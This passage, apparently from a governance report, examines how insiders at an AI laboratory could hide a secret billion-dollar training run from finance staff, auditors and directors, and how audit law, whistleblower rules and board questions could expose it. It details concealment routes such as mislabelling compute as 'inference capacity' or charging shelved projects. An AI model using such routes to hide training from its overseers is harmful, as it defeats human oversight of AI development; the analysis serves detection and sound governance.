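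In this case, nobody has lied to the finance department or broken a rule. A company could reduce the risk by letting one senior finance officer know the purpose of every secret project. That officer could compare the code names with the projects the board has approved, and would notice if the board hadn't approved Heron. This only works if the insiders don't choose the officer. The chief financial officer is the obvious candidate, but may be one of the insiders.

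### What internal auditors may examine

Internal auditors have much more freedom to ask about Heron. Under the standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, they should have unrestricted access to the records, systems, property and people they need. The head of internal audit, usually called the chief audit executive, reports to the board, typically through its audit committee. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes the job as telling directors how far they can trust what executives report, and cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention.

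Internal auditors could both read the invoice and question the engineers. They can also object to spending that the accountants have recorded correctly. A billion-dollar run that nobody with the authority had approved is an internal audit finding, wherever the cost appears in the accounts.

Internal auditors, however, examine only what is in their audit plan. According to Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, the chief audit executive ranks the company's risks and proposes a list of audits for the year, which the board or one of its committees approves. Auditors typically examine high-risk areas once a year, moderate ones every 12 to 24 months and low-risk ones every 24 to 36 months. A 100-day training run could begin and end between two audits.

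Auditors who arrived later could still find the run if the usage records survived. In one of Gomez and colleagues' sample findings, a company deleted incident logs on its normal schedule before anyone could investigate. An unscheduled review can be quicker, at six to eight weeks. If it started within the first six weeks of a 100-day run, it would finish before the run did, but somebody would have to give the auditors a reason to start, such as an analyst who never got a clear answer about the cost per million tokens. Schuett suggests that internal auditors also act as a contact for whistleblowers, because they don't report to the managers an employee might want to accuse, though this isn't one of their usual roles.

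Internal auditors are not always as independent in practice as they are on paper. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them, and that the value of internal audit depends heavily on the people doing it. Internal auditors uncovered the false entries at WorldCom, so determined ones can expose their own executives. But the profession has traditionally concentrated on finance, and Schuett doubts that many people know both auditing and AI. An auditor who can trace every charge on a cloud bill may not know how to recognize a training run in a scheduler's logs.

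### The proposals for AI laboratories

Schuett wants internal auditors to examine whether a company's tests for dangerous capabilities are reliable, its security is good enough and it keeps the promises in its safety framework. Gomez and colleagues turn this idea into a design, partly to help companies meet the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to assign responsibility for assurance about their most serious risks. They divide the work into audits of models, of the systems around them and of governance. Neither Schuett nor Gomez and colleagues propose checking what a laboratory uses its computing for.

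An auditor could stretch two items on the paper's list to include a secret run. One is "secure compute", which the paper lists among system-level risks, next to access controls and the protection of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The other is the governance audits, which cover who can override decisions. But the paper has no step for comparing a company's computing bill with its chip-hours, or its chip-hours with a list of approved projects.

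Their sample documents show how easily a team could miss the problem. The sample list of risks includes "Internal misuse of unreleased model for unauthorized purposes", which is close to what the insiders want a secret model for. It gets a rating of 8, while theft of model weights by a foreign state and misuse of a model for a cyberattack each get 15. The sample plan schedules 280 days of audits on cyber capability tests, safety filters and incident response, and none on internal misuse. These are only illustrations, and a real company could rank its risks differently. But most of the suggested tests also start from a model the auditors already know about, such as checking that the model a company released is the same one it tested for safety. Those tests would not reveal a model that nobody had mentioned to the auditors.

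The rules on access could make this worse. Gomez and colleagues suggest two tiers of auditor, because an auditor who can copy a model's weights is a security risk. Generalists would see policies, staff files and finance records. Technical specialists would see model weights, test results and security logs in a closed environment that prevents copying. In a hidden run, the generalists would see a billion dollars of research computing with nothing wrong in the paperwork, and the specialists would see the models that the company showed them. The chief audit executive would have to combine the two groups' findings, and would need a reason to do so.

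Hiring an outside firm to do the work would not obviously help. Gomez and colleagues expect outsiders to look more independent but to know less about the company's systems, and the company is likely to restrict what it shows them. Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent internal head who brings in specialists for particular jobs.

An executive could also refuse to let the auditors examine Heron by saying it is too sensitive. Gomez and colleagues recommend that auditors who cannot get technical access offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions. If the auditors followed that advice, their report to the board would name an area they had not been allowed to check. That could be more dangerous for insiders trying to hide the run from the directors than a vague but cooperative answer.

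It isn't clear how many laboratories have internal auditors. Based on public information in 2024, Schuett thought that no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function, though some might have had one they hadn't disclosed. Gomez and colleagues, writing in December 2025, don't name any laboratory that has one. They say internal audit is standard at listed companies, so Anthropic may well have started setting up the function when it prepared its stock-market filing. A laboratory inside a listed parent such as Alphabet is presumably covered by the parent's internal auditors, who also have many other businesses to cover.

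## The law on false records and on withholding information from auditors

At a company that files reports with the SEC, knowingly mislabeling a purchase request or a computing job can be illegal even when the recorded amount is correct. Congress passed the main rules in 1977 as part of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, after hundreds of American companies admitted making questionable payments, many of which they had disguised in their accounts.

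### Accuracy without a threshold

Under section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act, companies must keep records that reflect their transactions accurately and fairly, in reasonable detail. Their internal controls must also give reasonable assurance that, among other things, staff make transactions and use assets only as management has authorised. The U.S. Code defines "reasonable" here as what would satisfy "prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". These requirements have no materiality threshold, although the records need not be perfect.

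In SAB 99, the SEC's staff warn that a small deliberate error can break this rule. To judge whether it does, they consider how significant the error is, how it arose, what it would cost to correct and how clear the accounting guidance is. Suppose someone at Microsoft deliberately charges $50 million of research computing to customer service, which is less than 1 percent of the auditor's estimated threshold. The company would struggle to justify not correcting the error, because the correction would cost almost nothing and few accountants would dispute where the expense belongs. However, the staff are mainly worried about managers who use small errors to adjust reported earnings, and an entry that only hides a model does not change earnings.

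Section 13(b)(5) fits a hidden run better because it forbids anyone to knowingly falsify a company's records or get around its controls. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under these accounting rules only for such knowing conduct. SEC Rule 13b2-1, reproduced in Deloitte's *Regulation 13b-2*, also forbids falsifying records but leaves out the word "knowingly", so the SEC can bring a civil case without proving what the person knew.

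It is hard to predict how a court would treat a mislabelled training run. In 1999 the SEC's staff knew of only one court decision that discussed section 13(b)(2) in any detail, and courts had generally held that investors could not sue under it. The cases below all settled, with the company or executive accepting a penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no judge tested the SEC's reading of the law.

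### When "inference capacity" is a false record

Suppose the insiders in version B describe the rented computing as "inference capacity" on the purchase request, and an accountant copies the phrase into the ledger. The Exchange Act defines records to include documents of any type, including information in machine language, so the request and the ledger description are both records, and the tags on computing jobs probably are too. If the insiders know that the chips will train a secret model, they have falsified a record. It is no defence that the billion dollars is the right amount, or that the company received all the computing it paid for.

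The insiders could try to defend the word "inference", which might be literally true of much of the run. Training a modern model involves a lot of inference, because the model produces huge numbers of practice answers, which software scores and engineers use to improve it. But records have to be fair as well as accurate, and a finance officer would take "inference capacity" to mean chips for running finished models, which is why the insiders chose the phrase.

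The table applies the same reasoning to other labels for chips that end up training the secret model. The right-hand column is a judgement about how the rules would apply, not settled law.

| Label in the records | Circumstances | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| "Inference capacity" | The insiders planned the run from the start | False |
| "Inference capacity" | The chips served customers until the insiders moved them | True when written, but false for later months charged under the same label |
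| The name of a shelved research project | The insiders moved the project's chips to the run | False, although research expense is correct |
| "Research computing" | The company has no special rules on training runs | Vague but true |
| "Project Heron" | An authorised finance officer knows the real purpose | True |

If insiders charge the run to a shelved research project, the record is false even though the financial statements are correct. The insiders might argue that section 13(b)(2) covers transactions and the disposition of assets, and that the company has only moved its own chips from one job to another. The SEC could answer that the company records a cost for those chips every month under the name of a project that no longer exists.

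"Research computing" is a harder label to judge. In the closest precedent, the SEC (2019) charged Telefônica Brasil, a telecommunications company, over tickets and hospitality it gave to about 93 government officials at the 2014 World Cup and about 34 at a football tournament the year before. The company recorded the spending as "publicity institutional events" or "advertising & publicity", according to the law firm Willkie (2019). Taking guests to a match is arguably a kind of publicity, so these labels were vague more than plainly untrue. The SEC still concluded that the records weren't accurate in reasonable detail, according to WSGR, another law firm. Telefônica Brasil paid $4.125 million, and the charges did not include bribery.

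The labels left out that the guests were officials, the fact that mattered most under the company's own anti-bribery rules. By the same logic, "research computing" is probably detailed enough at a company with no special rules on training. If a company required its board to approve every training run above a certain size, the label would leave out the fact on which that control depended, and the SEC would have a stronger case. Adopting such a rule would therefore make it legally riskier for anyone at a laboratory to hide a run behind a vague label.

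### Bribes recorded as consulting

The SEC has more often pursued outright false labels. Its *In the Matter of Paul A. Margis* (2018) concerns the chief executive of Panasonic Avionics, a Panasonic subsidiary that makes in-flight entertainment systems. Between 2007 and 2014, Margis authorised payments of more than $1.76 million to three people who did little or no work. One of them, while an official at a state-owned airline, had helped the subsidiary win business worth over $700 million.

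Margis paid all three through a supplier that otherwise wrote product manuals. The money came from an "Office of the President" budget that nobody else meaningfully reviewed, much like the "strategic reserve" a chief executive might set up for a secret training run. The SEC objected that the subsidiary had recorded the payments as consulting and that they had passed into Panasonic's accounts as ordinary selling and administrative expenses, though it did not dispute the amounts.

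The subsidiary had a procedure for hiring consultants, and Margis followed it for several others. The SEC treated bypassing it as circumventing the company's controls, even though Margis ran the subsidiary. So if a company's procedure required someone else's approval for a secret run, a chief executive who started one could not rely on the defence that "management" had authorised it.

Margis paid a $75,000 penalty, according to Willkie (2018), which would buy about 11 minutes of the billion-dollar run at $2 per chip-hour. Even smaller payments have led to charges. The SEC (2005) sued the agricultural company Monsanto over a $50,000 bribe to an Indonesian official, paid through false invoices, and over about $700,000 of other illegal or questionable payments. The Department of Justice's *Monsanto Company Charged with Bribing Indonesian Government Official* (2005) states that the bribe was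 falsely certified in the books as "consultant fees". Monsanto paid $1.5 million to the two agencies, and the manager who authorised the bribe later paid $30,000, according to the SEC (2007). Fines like these would hardly deter someone planning to spend a billion dollars, but a wilful violation of the Exchange Act can also bring up to 20 years in prison.

These cases are an imperfect guide to a hidden run. Almost no consulting took place in the Panasonic case, whereas a company hiding a run gets the computing it pays for and may lawfully train a model with it. Regulators might take less interest in a false project name if they found no bribe or theft behind it.

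### What the auditor must report

A deliberately false record is an illegal act, and section 10A of the Exchange Act requires external auditors to respond to illegal acts of any size. An auditor who learns of a possible illegal act must judge whether it probably occurred and what effect it could have on the accounts, including any fines. The auditor must then tell management and make sure the audit committee is adequately informed, unless the act is "clearly inconsequential". This duty would be a serious problem for insiders who had hidden the run from the audit committee.

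Auditors have to search only for illegal acts that would directly and materially affect the figures. They have to look into other illegal acts only if they come across information suggesting one. An auditor testing how compute spending is split between research and customers might find chips tagged as serving customers that had handled no requests. The tagging could be careless, and the PCAOB acknowledges that intent is difficult to determine. A message telling an engineer to change the tags would be much stronger evidence that they were deliberately falsified.

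The auditor has to go beyond the audit committee only if the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts, senior managers and the board have failed to deal with it in time, and that failure is serious enough that the auditor expects to resign or depart from its standard opinion. The auditor then reports to the full board, and the company has one business day to notify the SEC. If the company doesn't, the auditor must send its report to the SEC by the next business day, whether or not it resigns.

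If a false label left the accounts correct, the audit committee would learn about it, but the auditor would not normally have a duty under section 10A to tell the SEC. Even a fine as large as Telefônica Brasil's would be only about 3 percent of OpenAI's estimated materiality threshold.

### Misleading the auditor, and staying silent

Before an auditor signs its opinion, senior executives sign a management representation letter confirming that they have recorded all transactions properly, made all financial records available and disclosed any fraud by managers that they know about. A separate provision of the U.S. Code requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify that they have told the auditor and the audit committee of any fraud involving managers, "whether or not material". An executive who had used the company's chips to build a private model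 would have to admit it or sign a false statement, but one who had built a secret model for the company could argue that there was no fraud to disclose.

Under SEC Rule 13b2-2, directors and officers may not make materially false statements to the auditor. Margis broke this rule by signing letters stating that the subsidiary's financial controls had no significant deficiencies. A chief executive who had avoided a required board approval for a billion-dollar compute run might have to sign a letter making the same statement.

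The rule is more lenient about silence. Executives may not omit a material fact if the omission makes something they have said misleading, but they don't have to volunteer everything an auditor might find interesting. The SEC charged Vince McMahon, who ran the wrestling company WWE, over two undisclosed agreements to pay $10.5 million to two women. According to the SEC's *Vince McMahon, Former CEO of WWE, Charged for Failure to Disclose* (2025), McMahon signed both agreements partly on WWE's behalf and didn't tell the board, the legal department, the accountants or the auditor. BCLP's *SEC Doesn't Like Secret Hush Money Deals Either* reports that the only copies were at his lawyer's office.

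McMahon had also signed representation letters that didn't mention the agreements. Because WWE had not recorded the payments it owed, it overstated its net income by about 8 percent in 2018 and 1.7 percent in 2021. The SEC called both errors material, and McMahon paid a $400,000 penalty and returned $1.33 million to WWE. An insider who hid a training run but recorded its full cost would not cause this kind of error, so the SEC would find it harder to show that the silence was unlawful.

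The SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003) extended the rule to people acting under an executive's direction. An engineer who gives the auditor a false explanation at an executive's request could break it, as could a supplier who sends a misleading confirmation. Neither has to intend to distort the accounts. In the SEC's example, an officer trying to conceal embezzlement stops an auditor from carrying out a required test. The officer breaks the rule by failing to consider that the auditor might then miss a material error.

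This extension applies only to conduct that could make the financial statements materially misleading. Insiders who tell the auditor a false story that doesn't affect any figure might not violate it, although they would still violate section 13(b)(5) if they wrote the same story into the company's records. The SEC also declined to cover lies told to internal auditors, because it had written the rule to protect the independent audit.

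### When a company refuses to show its usage records

If an executive refuses to give the auditor a list of training projects and their chip-hours because the list is secret, the auditor can look for other evidence. If it can't find enough, it can give a qualified opinion, which makes an exception for the accounts it could not check, or a disclaimer, which gives no opinion. It can also resign. Under PCAOB standards, auditors ordinarily choose a disclaimer when the company itself has significantly restricted the audit. The SEC generally doesn't accept annual accounts with a disclaimer or an opinion qualified for missing evidence, so a listed company in this position could miss its filing deadline and eventually lose its listing.

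Few executives would risk that to protect a list of projects. But the auditor can make the threat only if it needs the list to form an opinion, and it usually doesn't. To check a single total for computing costs, it needs contracts, invoices and confirmations from suppliers.

Even when a company reports research and customer costs separately, the auditor can check the split without opening the research records:

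research chip-hours = all chip-hours − chip-hours used for customers and other non-research work

If the company used 5 billion chip-hours and the auditor can trace 1.5 billion to customers and other non-research work, the remaining 3.5 billion went to research, regardless of how many projects used them. The auditor needs good records of the total and of the non-research work, but the insiders have no reason to withhold either if they labelled the run as research. If they labelled it as serving customers, the auditor will ask for the matching customer requests, and refusing to provide them would put the company's clean audit opinion at risk. The exception may be a company as large as Microsoft, where a billion dollars is below the estimated materiality threshold.

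An auditor would have a better reason to demand project records if the company had treated part of a model's development cost as an asset, if there were signs that chips had gone to a business owned by an executive, or if there were evidence of deliberately false tags. The SEC's staff write in SAB 99 that auditors who learn of intentional misstatements may have to reassess the risks, change their tests and consider resigning. So once an auditor has found one deliberate lie, the company could lose its clean opinion by refusing to provide records, even if the auditor would accept that refusal in an ordinary year.

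### The national security exception

An executive could also refuse by claiming that the run is secret government work. Section 13(b)(3) of the Exchange Act makes an exception for national security, but only under a specific written directive from the head of a federal department or agency responsible for national security, acting under authority from the president. Insiders acting alone could not obtain one. The directive must set out the facts it applies to, and it expires after a year unless the agency head renews it in writing. Every October, the agency head sends the House and Senate intelligence committees a summary of the directives in force over the past year.

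President George W. Bush assigned the president's part in this process to the Director of National Intelligence in the *Memorandum of May 5, 2006* (White House, 2006). The director could then authorise agency heads to issue directives and, as an agency head, could presumably issue them too. *Intelligence Czar Can Waive SEC Rules* (Kopecki, 2006) reported that officials believed no president had delegated this power before. The White House would not say whether anyone had used it. The memorandum has no expiry date, but a president can revoke it or give the task to someone else.

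The exception removes only the section 13(b)(2) duties to keep accurate records and adequate controls. It doesn't mention the auditor's duties under section 10A, the ban on misleading auditors or the duty to file audited accounts. An early draft, *Proposed Amendatory Language (S. 305)* (1977), would also have excused false entries and misleading statements to accountants, but only where needed to protect classified information. The version Congress passed excuses fewer duties but isn't limited to classified information.

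Congress added the ban on knowingly falsifying records in 1988 and did not extend the exception to it. A company with a directive might still argue that the ban doesn't apply, because the ban covers only the records that section 13(b)(2) requires. The statute's wording does not clearly settle the point.

A laboratory that trained a billion-dollar model for an intelligence agency could therefore have a lawful reason to leave the model's purpose out of its books. Its auditor would still need evidence that the spending was genuine, and defence contractors often use auditors with security clearances for this. An auditor told that a project was too secret to discuss could ask who had signed the directive and when it expired, although the directive might itself be classified.

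## What an audit committee can ask for and find out

An executive who won't show usage records to the external auditor can often argue that the auditor doesn't need them. That argument is weaker against the audit committee, the directors who hire the auditor. At a US listed company, the committee can question any executive and start its own investigation at the company's expense. A committee that suspected a hidden billion-dollar training run could probably find it within weeks. But it would first need a reason for suspicion, and most of what it reads comes from executives or from auditors who test the accounts.

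### The committee's legal powers

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 301 required the SEC to bar exchanges from listing companies without a suitable audit committee, which the SEC did in *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*. The current text of the resulting rule, 10A-3, is in *Listing standards relating to audit committees* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

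Every audit committee member must be a director who is independent of management. Apart from pay for serving on the board, members may not take consulting, advisory or other fees from the company, even through a spouse. They also may not be affiliated with the company, which rules out its executives. At a newly listed company, only one member has to pass these tests for the first 90 days, and a majority must for the rest of the first year.

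The committee hires, pays and oversees the external auditor, and settles any disagreement between the auditor and management over financial reporting. It can also hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company has to pay them whatever the committee decides is appropriate. The rule doesn't limit these advisers to accountants, so a committee could hire an engineer to read the logs of the software that schedules jobs on the chips, and the chief financial officer could not block the expense.

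Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets any director of a company incorporated there examine its records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position. Finding out what a billion dollars bought would surely qualify. Directors could cite this right in reply to an executive, who might object that the rule gives the committee advisers only for its own duties, which concern accounts and audits, not research projects.

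The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq both normally require an audit committee to have at least three members who can read financial statements, but neither requires any member to understand AI. The New York exchange also requires companies to have an internal audit function, and requires the committee to meet separately with management, the internal auditors and the external auditor. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, does not require an internal audit function.

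### What reaches the committee in a year

The external auditor supplies much of the committee's information, and the PCAOB's *AS 1301* lists what the auditor must tell the committee. Each year's audit starts with an engagement letter that sets out its terms. The letter states that the audit isn't designed to detect immaterial fraud, which at Microsoft could include a false entry of a billion dollars.

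The auditor then gives the committee an overview of the audit plan and the risks it considers most serious. At an AI company these would probably be revenue, leases and the value of complicated financing. The auditor leaves out details that might help someone evade the tests. It also asks the committee about possible violations of law and any tips or complaints, so a director who had heard a rumour about a secret model could pass it on.

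Later the auditor reports what it found. The table follows the billion-dollar run through the main items.

| What the committee receives | Where the run could surface | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Significant unusual transactions | Version A, if a company that normally leases its chips buys $5 billion of them | Large data-centre orders are routine at the biggest companies |
| Errors the auditor found | Versions B and C, if insiders charged the run to customer service; version A, if depreciation started late | There is no error if insiders called the run research |
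| Weaknesses in controls | Version C, if one person can relabel a job without approval | The auditor looks for weaknesses that could make the accounts wrong |
| Difficulties during the audit | Any version, if executives withhold usage records | The auditor seldom needs those records |
| Private meetings with auditors | Any version, if an auditor mentions an odd answer | The auditors may not have noticed anything odd |
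| Internal audit reports | Any version, if the report names a project closed to the auditors | Training may not be in the year's plan |
| Complaints | Any version, if an engineer reports the run | The complaint may go to somebody else |

The auditor has to tell the committee what it understands to be the business purpose, "or the lack thereof", of unusual transactions. This is the only routine item that covers what a purchase was for. In version A, the committee would hear what the insiders told everybody else, that the company was expanding a data centre. But a director who remembered the board's building plans could ask which site the chips were going to and which customers were waiting for them.

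The auditor tells the committee about errors even if it considers them immaterial. It provides a list of the errors the company has not corrected and discusses why they don't matter. It also reports corrected errors that its own tests found, unless they are clearly trivial. So if Microsoft's auditor found a billion dollars of research computing charged to customer service, it would report this to the directors as either a corrected or an uncorrected error. The error would probably appear as a reclassification between two expense lines, with no effect on profit, and a busy committee could pass over it quickly unless someone asked how so many chips came to be mislabeled.

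The PCAOB's *AS 1305* covers weaknesses in controls when the auditor gives an opinion only on the financial statements, as is normal in a company's first annual report after listing. A control is deficient if it doesn't let staff prevent or detect a misstatement in time. The auditor must report in writing any deficiency important enough to merit the committee's attention, and must separately identify material weaknesses. A material weakness leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement won't be prevented or detected in time.

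This definition covers a system that lets one engineer relabel a billion dollars of customer computing. It doesn't cover the lack of a way to tell the board which models the company is training, because the accounts can be right without that information. The committee also can't treat an auditor's silence as reassurance. The PCAOB tells auditors not to state in writing that they found no significant deficiencies, because readers might trust the statement too much.

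The auditor must also report significant difficulties, such as long delays, unreasonable restrictions or managers who withhold information it needs. If an executive refused to provide a list of training projects and the auditor then checked the total another way, the auditor might decide that it hadn't needed the list and not report the refusal. The refusal would be more likely to come up in a private meeting, if a director asked whether anyone had been uncooperative.

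Apart from these items, the committee sees totals. It compares the quarter's computing expense with the budget and the previous quarter, and asks about large differences. A run that fits within the research budget doesn't cause a large difference, and at a company growing as fast as Anthropic, even an unbudgeted billion dollars would be easy to explain away. Everything else is on the agenda because somebody judged it unusual, wrong or suspicious, so the committee will not hear of a run that is small beside the total and that nobody has flagged.

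### Time and expertise

The consulting and audit firm Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents US audit firms, surveyed 237 audit committee members for Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report 2025* (2025). The average quarterly meeting lasts 2 hours and 28 minutes, 16 minutes less than the year before, and the chair then takes about 11 minutes to report to the full board.

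Four such meetings come to just under ten hours a year. If Anthropic's committee met for the average time and discussed only the $69.8 billion of commitments and leases due in the year after September 2026, it would have about eight and a half minutes for each billion dollars. Members also read papers beforehand and talk between meetings, and a committee at a company that size may well meet longer. Of those surveyed, 88 percent thought they had enough time for the items on their agendas, which would not include a secret training run.

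The same survey found that all board members can see the audit committee's materials at 81 percent of companies. A chief executive who sits on the board could therefore learn from those materials that the committee has begun asking about chips, unless the chair keeps the relevant papers separate.

The audit committee usually isn't the body responsible for AI. In the 2025 survey, 58 percent of respondents said the full board oversaw AI governance, 20 percent said the audit committee and 10 percent said a risk committee. PwC had found nearly the same split in 2024, according to its guide *Oversight in the AI era* (2025). The largest companies delegate more, with nearly half of Fortune 100 boards assigning AI to a specific committee, according to JD Supra's *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026). If that is a safety committee, it may hear about models but not spending, while the audit committee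 hears only about spending.

Many directors say their boards need to know more about AI. In Deloitte's 2026 *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition*, 82 percent of nearly 250 respondents called their oversight of AI governance emerging or limited, and 70 percent named technology, including AI, as the skill their committee most needed. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, which covered about 600 directors of US public companies, found that 71 percent thought their board had to strengthen its AI skills. Yet only 27 percent considered specialised expertise very important when choosing the next director, compared with 81 percent for fit with the board's culture.

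Few audit committees seem to raise the use of AI themselves. In the survey cited in the CAQ's *Three trends shaping business strategy in 2026* (2026), nearly a quarter of audit partners, the senior accountants who lead audits, said their largest client's audit committee had brought it up without prompting. Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI* (2026) reports that 57 percent of partners in the same survey listed AI governance among the biggest challenges for these committees, and 51 percent listed cybersecurity.

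Most of these directors oversee companies that use AI, and the firms asking the questions sell advice on it. Directors at a frontier laboratory probably know more about the technology, but the advice directors receive doesn't address hidden models. PwC suggests that a company keep an inventory of the AI it uses and rank the models by risk. Management compiles that inventory, so insiders hiding a model would leave it off.

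Directors may do better to start by asking about money. In PwC's 2026 survey, 44 percent of directors listed heavy AI investment without clear returns among their main worries. A director who asks what the company got for its research computing has an ordinary commercial reason to request a list of projects, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

### Must directors have a way of finding out?

Delaware law governs many large US companies, including Anthropic, though Microsoft is incorporated in Washington and SpaceX in Texas. Delaware courts have held since the *Caremark* decision of 1996 that directors must make a good-faith effort to learn what is going on in their company. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's Supreme Court said directors fail in this duty if they set up no reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore the information it produces. Shareholders who sue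 must show bad faith, not just carelessness, so most of these suits are dismissed early.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that some suits against directors for failed oversight survive a motion to dismiss. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no food-safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss food safety and did not require managers to report on it. The directors pointed out that the company was subject to food-safety regulation and that managers discussed operations with them. The court let the suit proceed anyway, because the board itself needed some system for monitoring a risk that was "mission critical" to a company that sold only ice cream.

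Shareholders sued Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had made its audit committee responsible for risk, but the committee concentrated on financial risks and did not regularly discuss aircraft safety. The Delaware Court of Chancery let the suit proceed in 2021, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

Read broadly, these decisions cover undisclosed training, because powerful models are as central to a frontier laboratory's business as ice cream was to Blue Bell's. California's SB 53 also requires the largest developers to assess the catastrophic risks of models they use only internally, which they can't do if the assessors don't know a model exists. A board that gets no regular report on the company's largest training runs, and has no way to check one, is in much the same position as Blue Bell's board.

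On the narrow reading, "good faith" requires directors to make an honest attempt at a reporting system, but the system doesn't have to be one that would defeat a liar. A board has such a system if its safety committee hears about every model the executives disclose, and directors may generally rely on what officers tell them. Courts have also hesitated to apply the duty where the company broke no law, and training a model in secret isn't a crime in itself. After hackers compromised the software company SolarWinds's updates, shareholders complained that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for over two years. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022, partly because the shareholders had not shown that the company violated any law.

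The narrow reading probably better predicts the outcome for any laboratory whose board gets regular safety reports. The broad reading has a real chance of prevailing against a board that gets none. In both cases the claim comes after the harm, so its main value is to give directors a personal reason to ask questions beforehand. A director who receives an engineer's complaint about a secret model and does nothing is much closer to bad faith than one who never heard about it. Officers have owed a similar duty since the *McDonald's* decision of 2023, so a chief financial officer who came across the run might have to tell the board.

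### Is a secret run an accounting complaint?

Rule 10A-3 requires every audit committee to set up two procedures for complaints. One handles complaints from anybody about "accounting, internal accounting controls, or auditing matters". The other lets employees raise concerns about "questionable accounting or auditing matters" confidentially and anonymously. The SEC left the details to each committee, as Mondaq's *SEC adopts standards relating to listed company audit committees* explains. Many companies run a single hotline for everything from expenses fraud to harassment, and their legal or compliance staff decide which reports go to the audit committee.

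An engineer who knows about the run can describe it in several ways. The description could determine who reads the report, and it affects whether the engineer is legally protected from retaliation. Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe, even if mistakenly, is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a violation of any SEC rule, or a breach of federal law on defrauding shareholders. The answers below are judgements about cases that no court has decided.

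| What the engineer reports | An accounting complaint? | Protected by section 806? |
|---|---|---|
| The company is training a huge model and the board doesn't know | Probably not | Doubtful, unless the engineer has reason to think investors are being deceived |
| The run uses chips that the company approved for another project | Probably, as a complaint about controls | Arguable, since the ban on evading controls is in a statute and not an SEC rule |
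| A manager told the engineer to tag the run as serving customers | Yes | Probably, because SEC Rule 13b2-1 forbids false records |
| An executive is passing the model to a private business | Yes, if it involves misuse of company assets | Probably, as suspected fraud |

An engineer worried about a secret model would most naturally make the first report, but there are the weakest grounds for sending that one to the committee. A compliance officer might treat it as a research dispute and forward it to the head of research, who could be one of the insiders. An engineer who had been told to change a tag would do better to start by reporting that instruction.

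Section 806 covers reports to a supervisor, to someone at the company with authority to investigate, to a federal agency or to Congress. It does not cover leaks to journalists. An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor and can win back the job and lost pay. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment, but not that the employer meant to retaliate.

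A second law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, is more generous but protects only people who have reported to the SEC, as the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018). It offers double back pay, and it pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. On a settlement the size of Telefônica Brasil's, the award would be between about $410,000 and $1.24 million, which may not be much to an engineer who owns shares in a frontier laboratory.

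California's SB 53 addresses the engineer's real concern more directly. It protects employees who report that a frontier developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's own rules. The largest developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding anyone the report accuses. A report about a secret run could therefore reach the board without alleging an accounting problem. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may not include an engineer who keeps a cluster running. An engineer who isn't covered would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law.

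Confidentiality agreements are less of an obstacle than they seem. SEC rules forbid companies to use them to stop people from contacting the agency, and a 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. Anonymity is harder to protect, because if only a dozen engineers know about the run, the insiders have few people to suspect.

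The engineer could also tell the external auditor. The PCAOB requires auditors to pass on complaints about accounting or auditing to the audit committee, along with what they found. This route avoids the company's hotline, but the complaint still has to concern the accounts.

### Questions for management and the auditor

Insiders can keep quiet about training runs as long as nobody asks. If the directors ask a specific question, insiders must tell the truth or lie, and lying to the board is far easier to punish than silence. A committee can ask these six questions without technical knowledge, though it would want an engineer's help with some of the answers.

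1. **Which training runs used more than $100 million of computing this year, and who approved each one?** The committee should put this separately to the chief executive and the head of infrastructure, and include unreleased models. It should worry if nobody keeps such a list, if the list covers only released products, or if the two lists differ.

2. **How much of last quarter's computing can you match to a named project?** Some will always be left over, since engineers mislabel jobs and chips sit idle. The bad answer is a leftover of a billion dollars or more in an account such as "shared research" that has no owner.

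3. **Who in the finance department knows what each code-named project is for?** The committee should worry if no senior finance officer outside the team knows a project's purpose, or if the chief executive will explain it only in private.

4. **How soon would you notice a run that nobody had approved, and how soon could you stop it?** The billion-dollar run costs about $10 million a day, so a company that relies on monthly budget reviews could lose $300 million before anyone looked. Even stopping known spending can be slow. In Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026), most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause their use of AI if it went over its approved cost. The worst answer is that only the research department can see what is running.

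5. **Did anyone refuse you a record, or talk you out of asking for one?** This is for the external auditor and the head of internal audit, each alone with the committee. It catches refusals that the auditor later decided were unimportant. A committee should follow up if either of them dropped a request because a project was too sensitive, or accepted a manager's spreadsheet as proof of how the company used its chips.

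6. **What complaints have you received about computing or unreleased models, and who read them?** The general counsel should bring the complaints themselves, including those the company classed as safety or personnel matters. It is a bad sign if an executive who runs the training projects decides which complaints the directors see. No complaints at all could mean that nothing is wrong, or that the engineers don't know the channel exists, so the committee should ask a few of them whether they have heard of it.

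## Private laboratories compared with public parent companies

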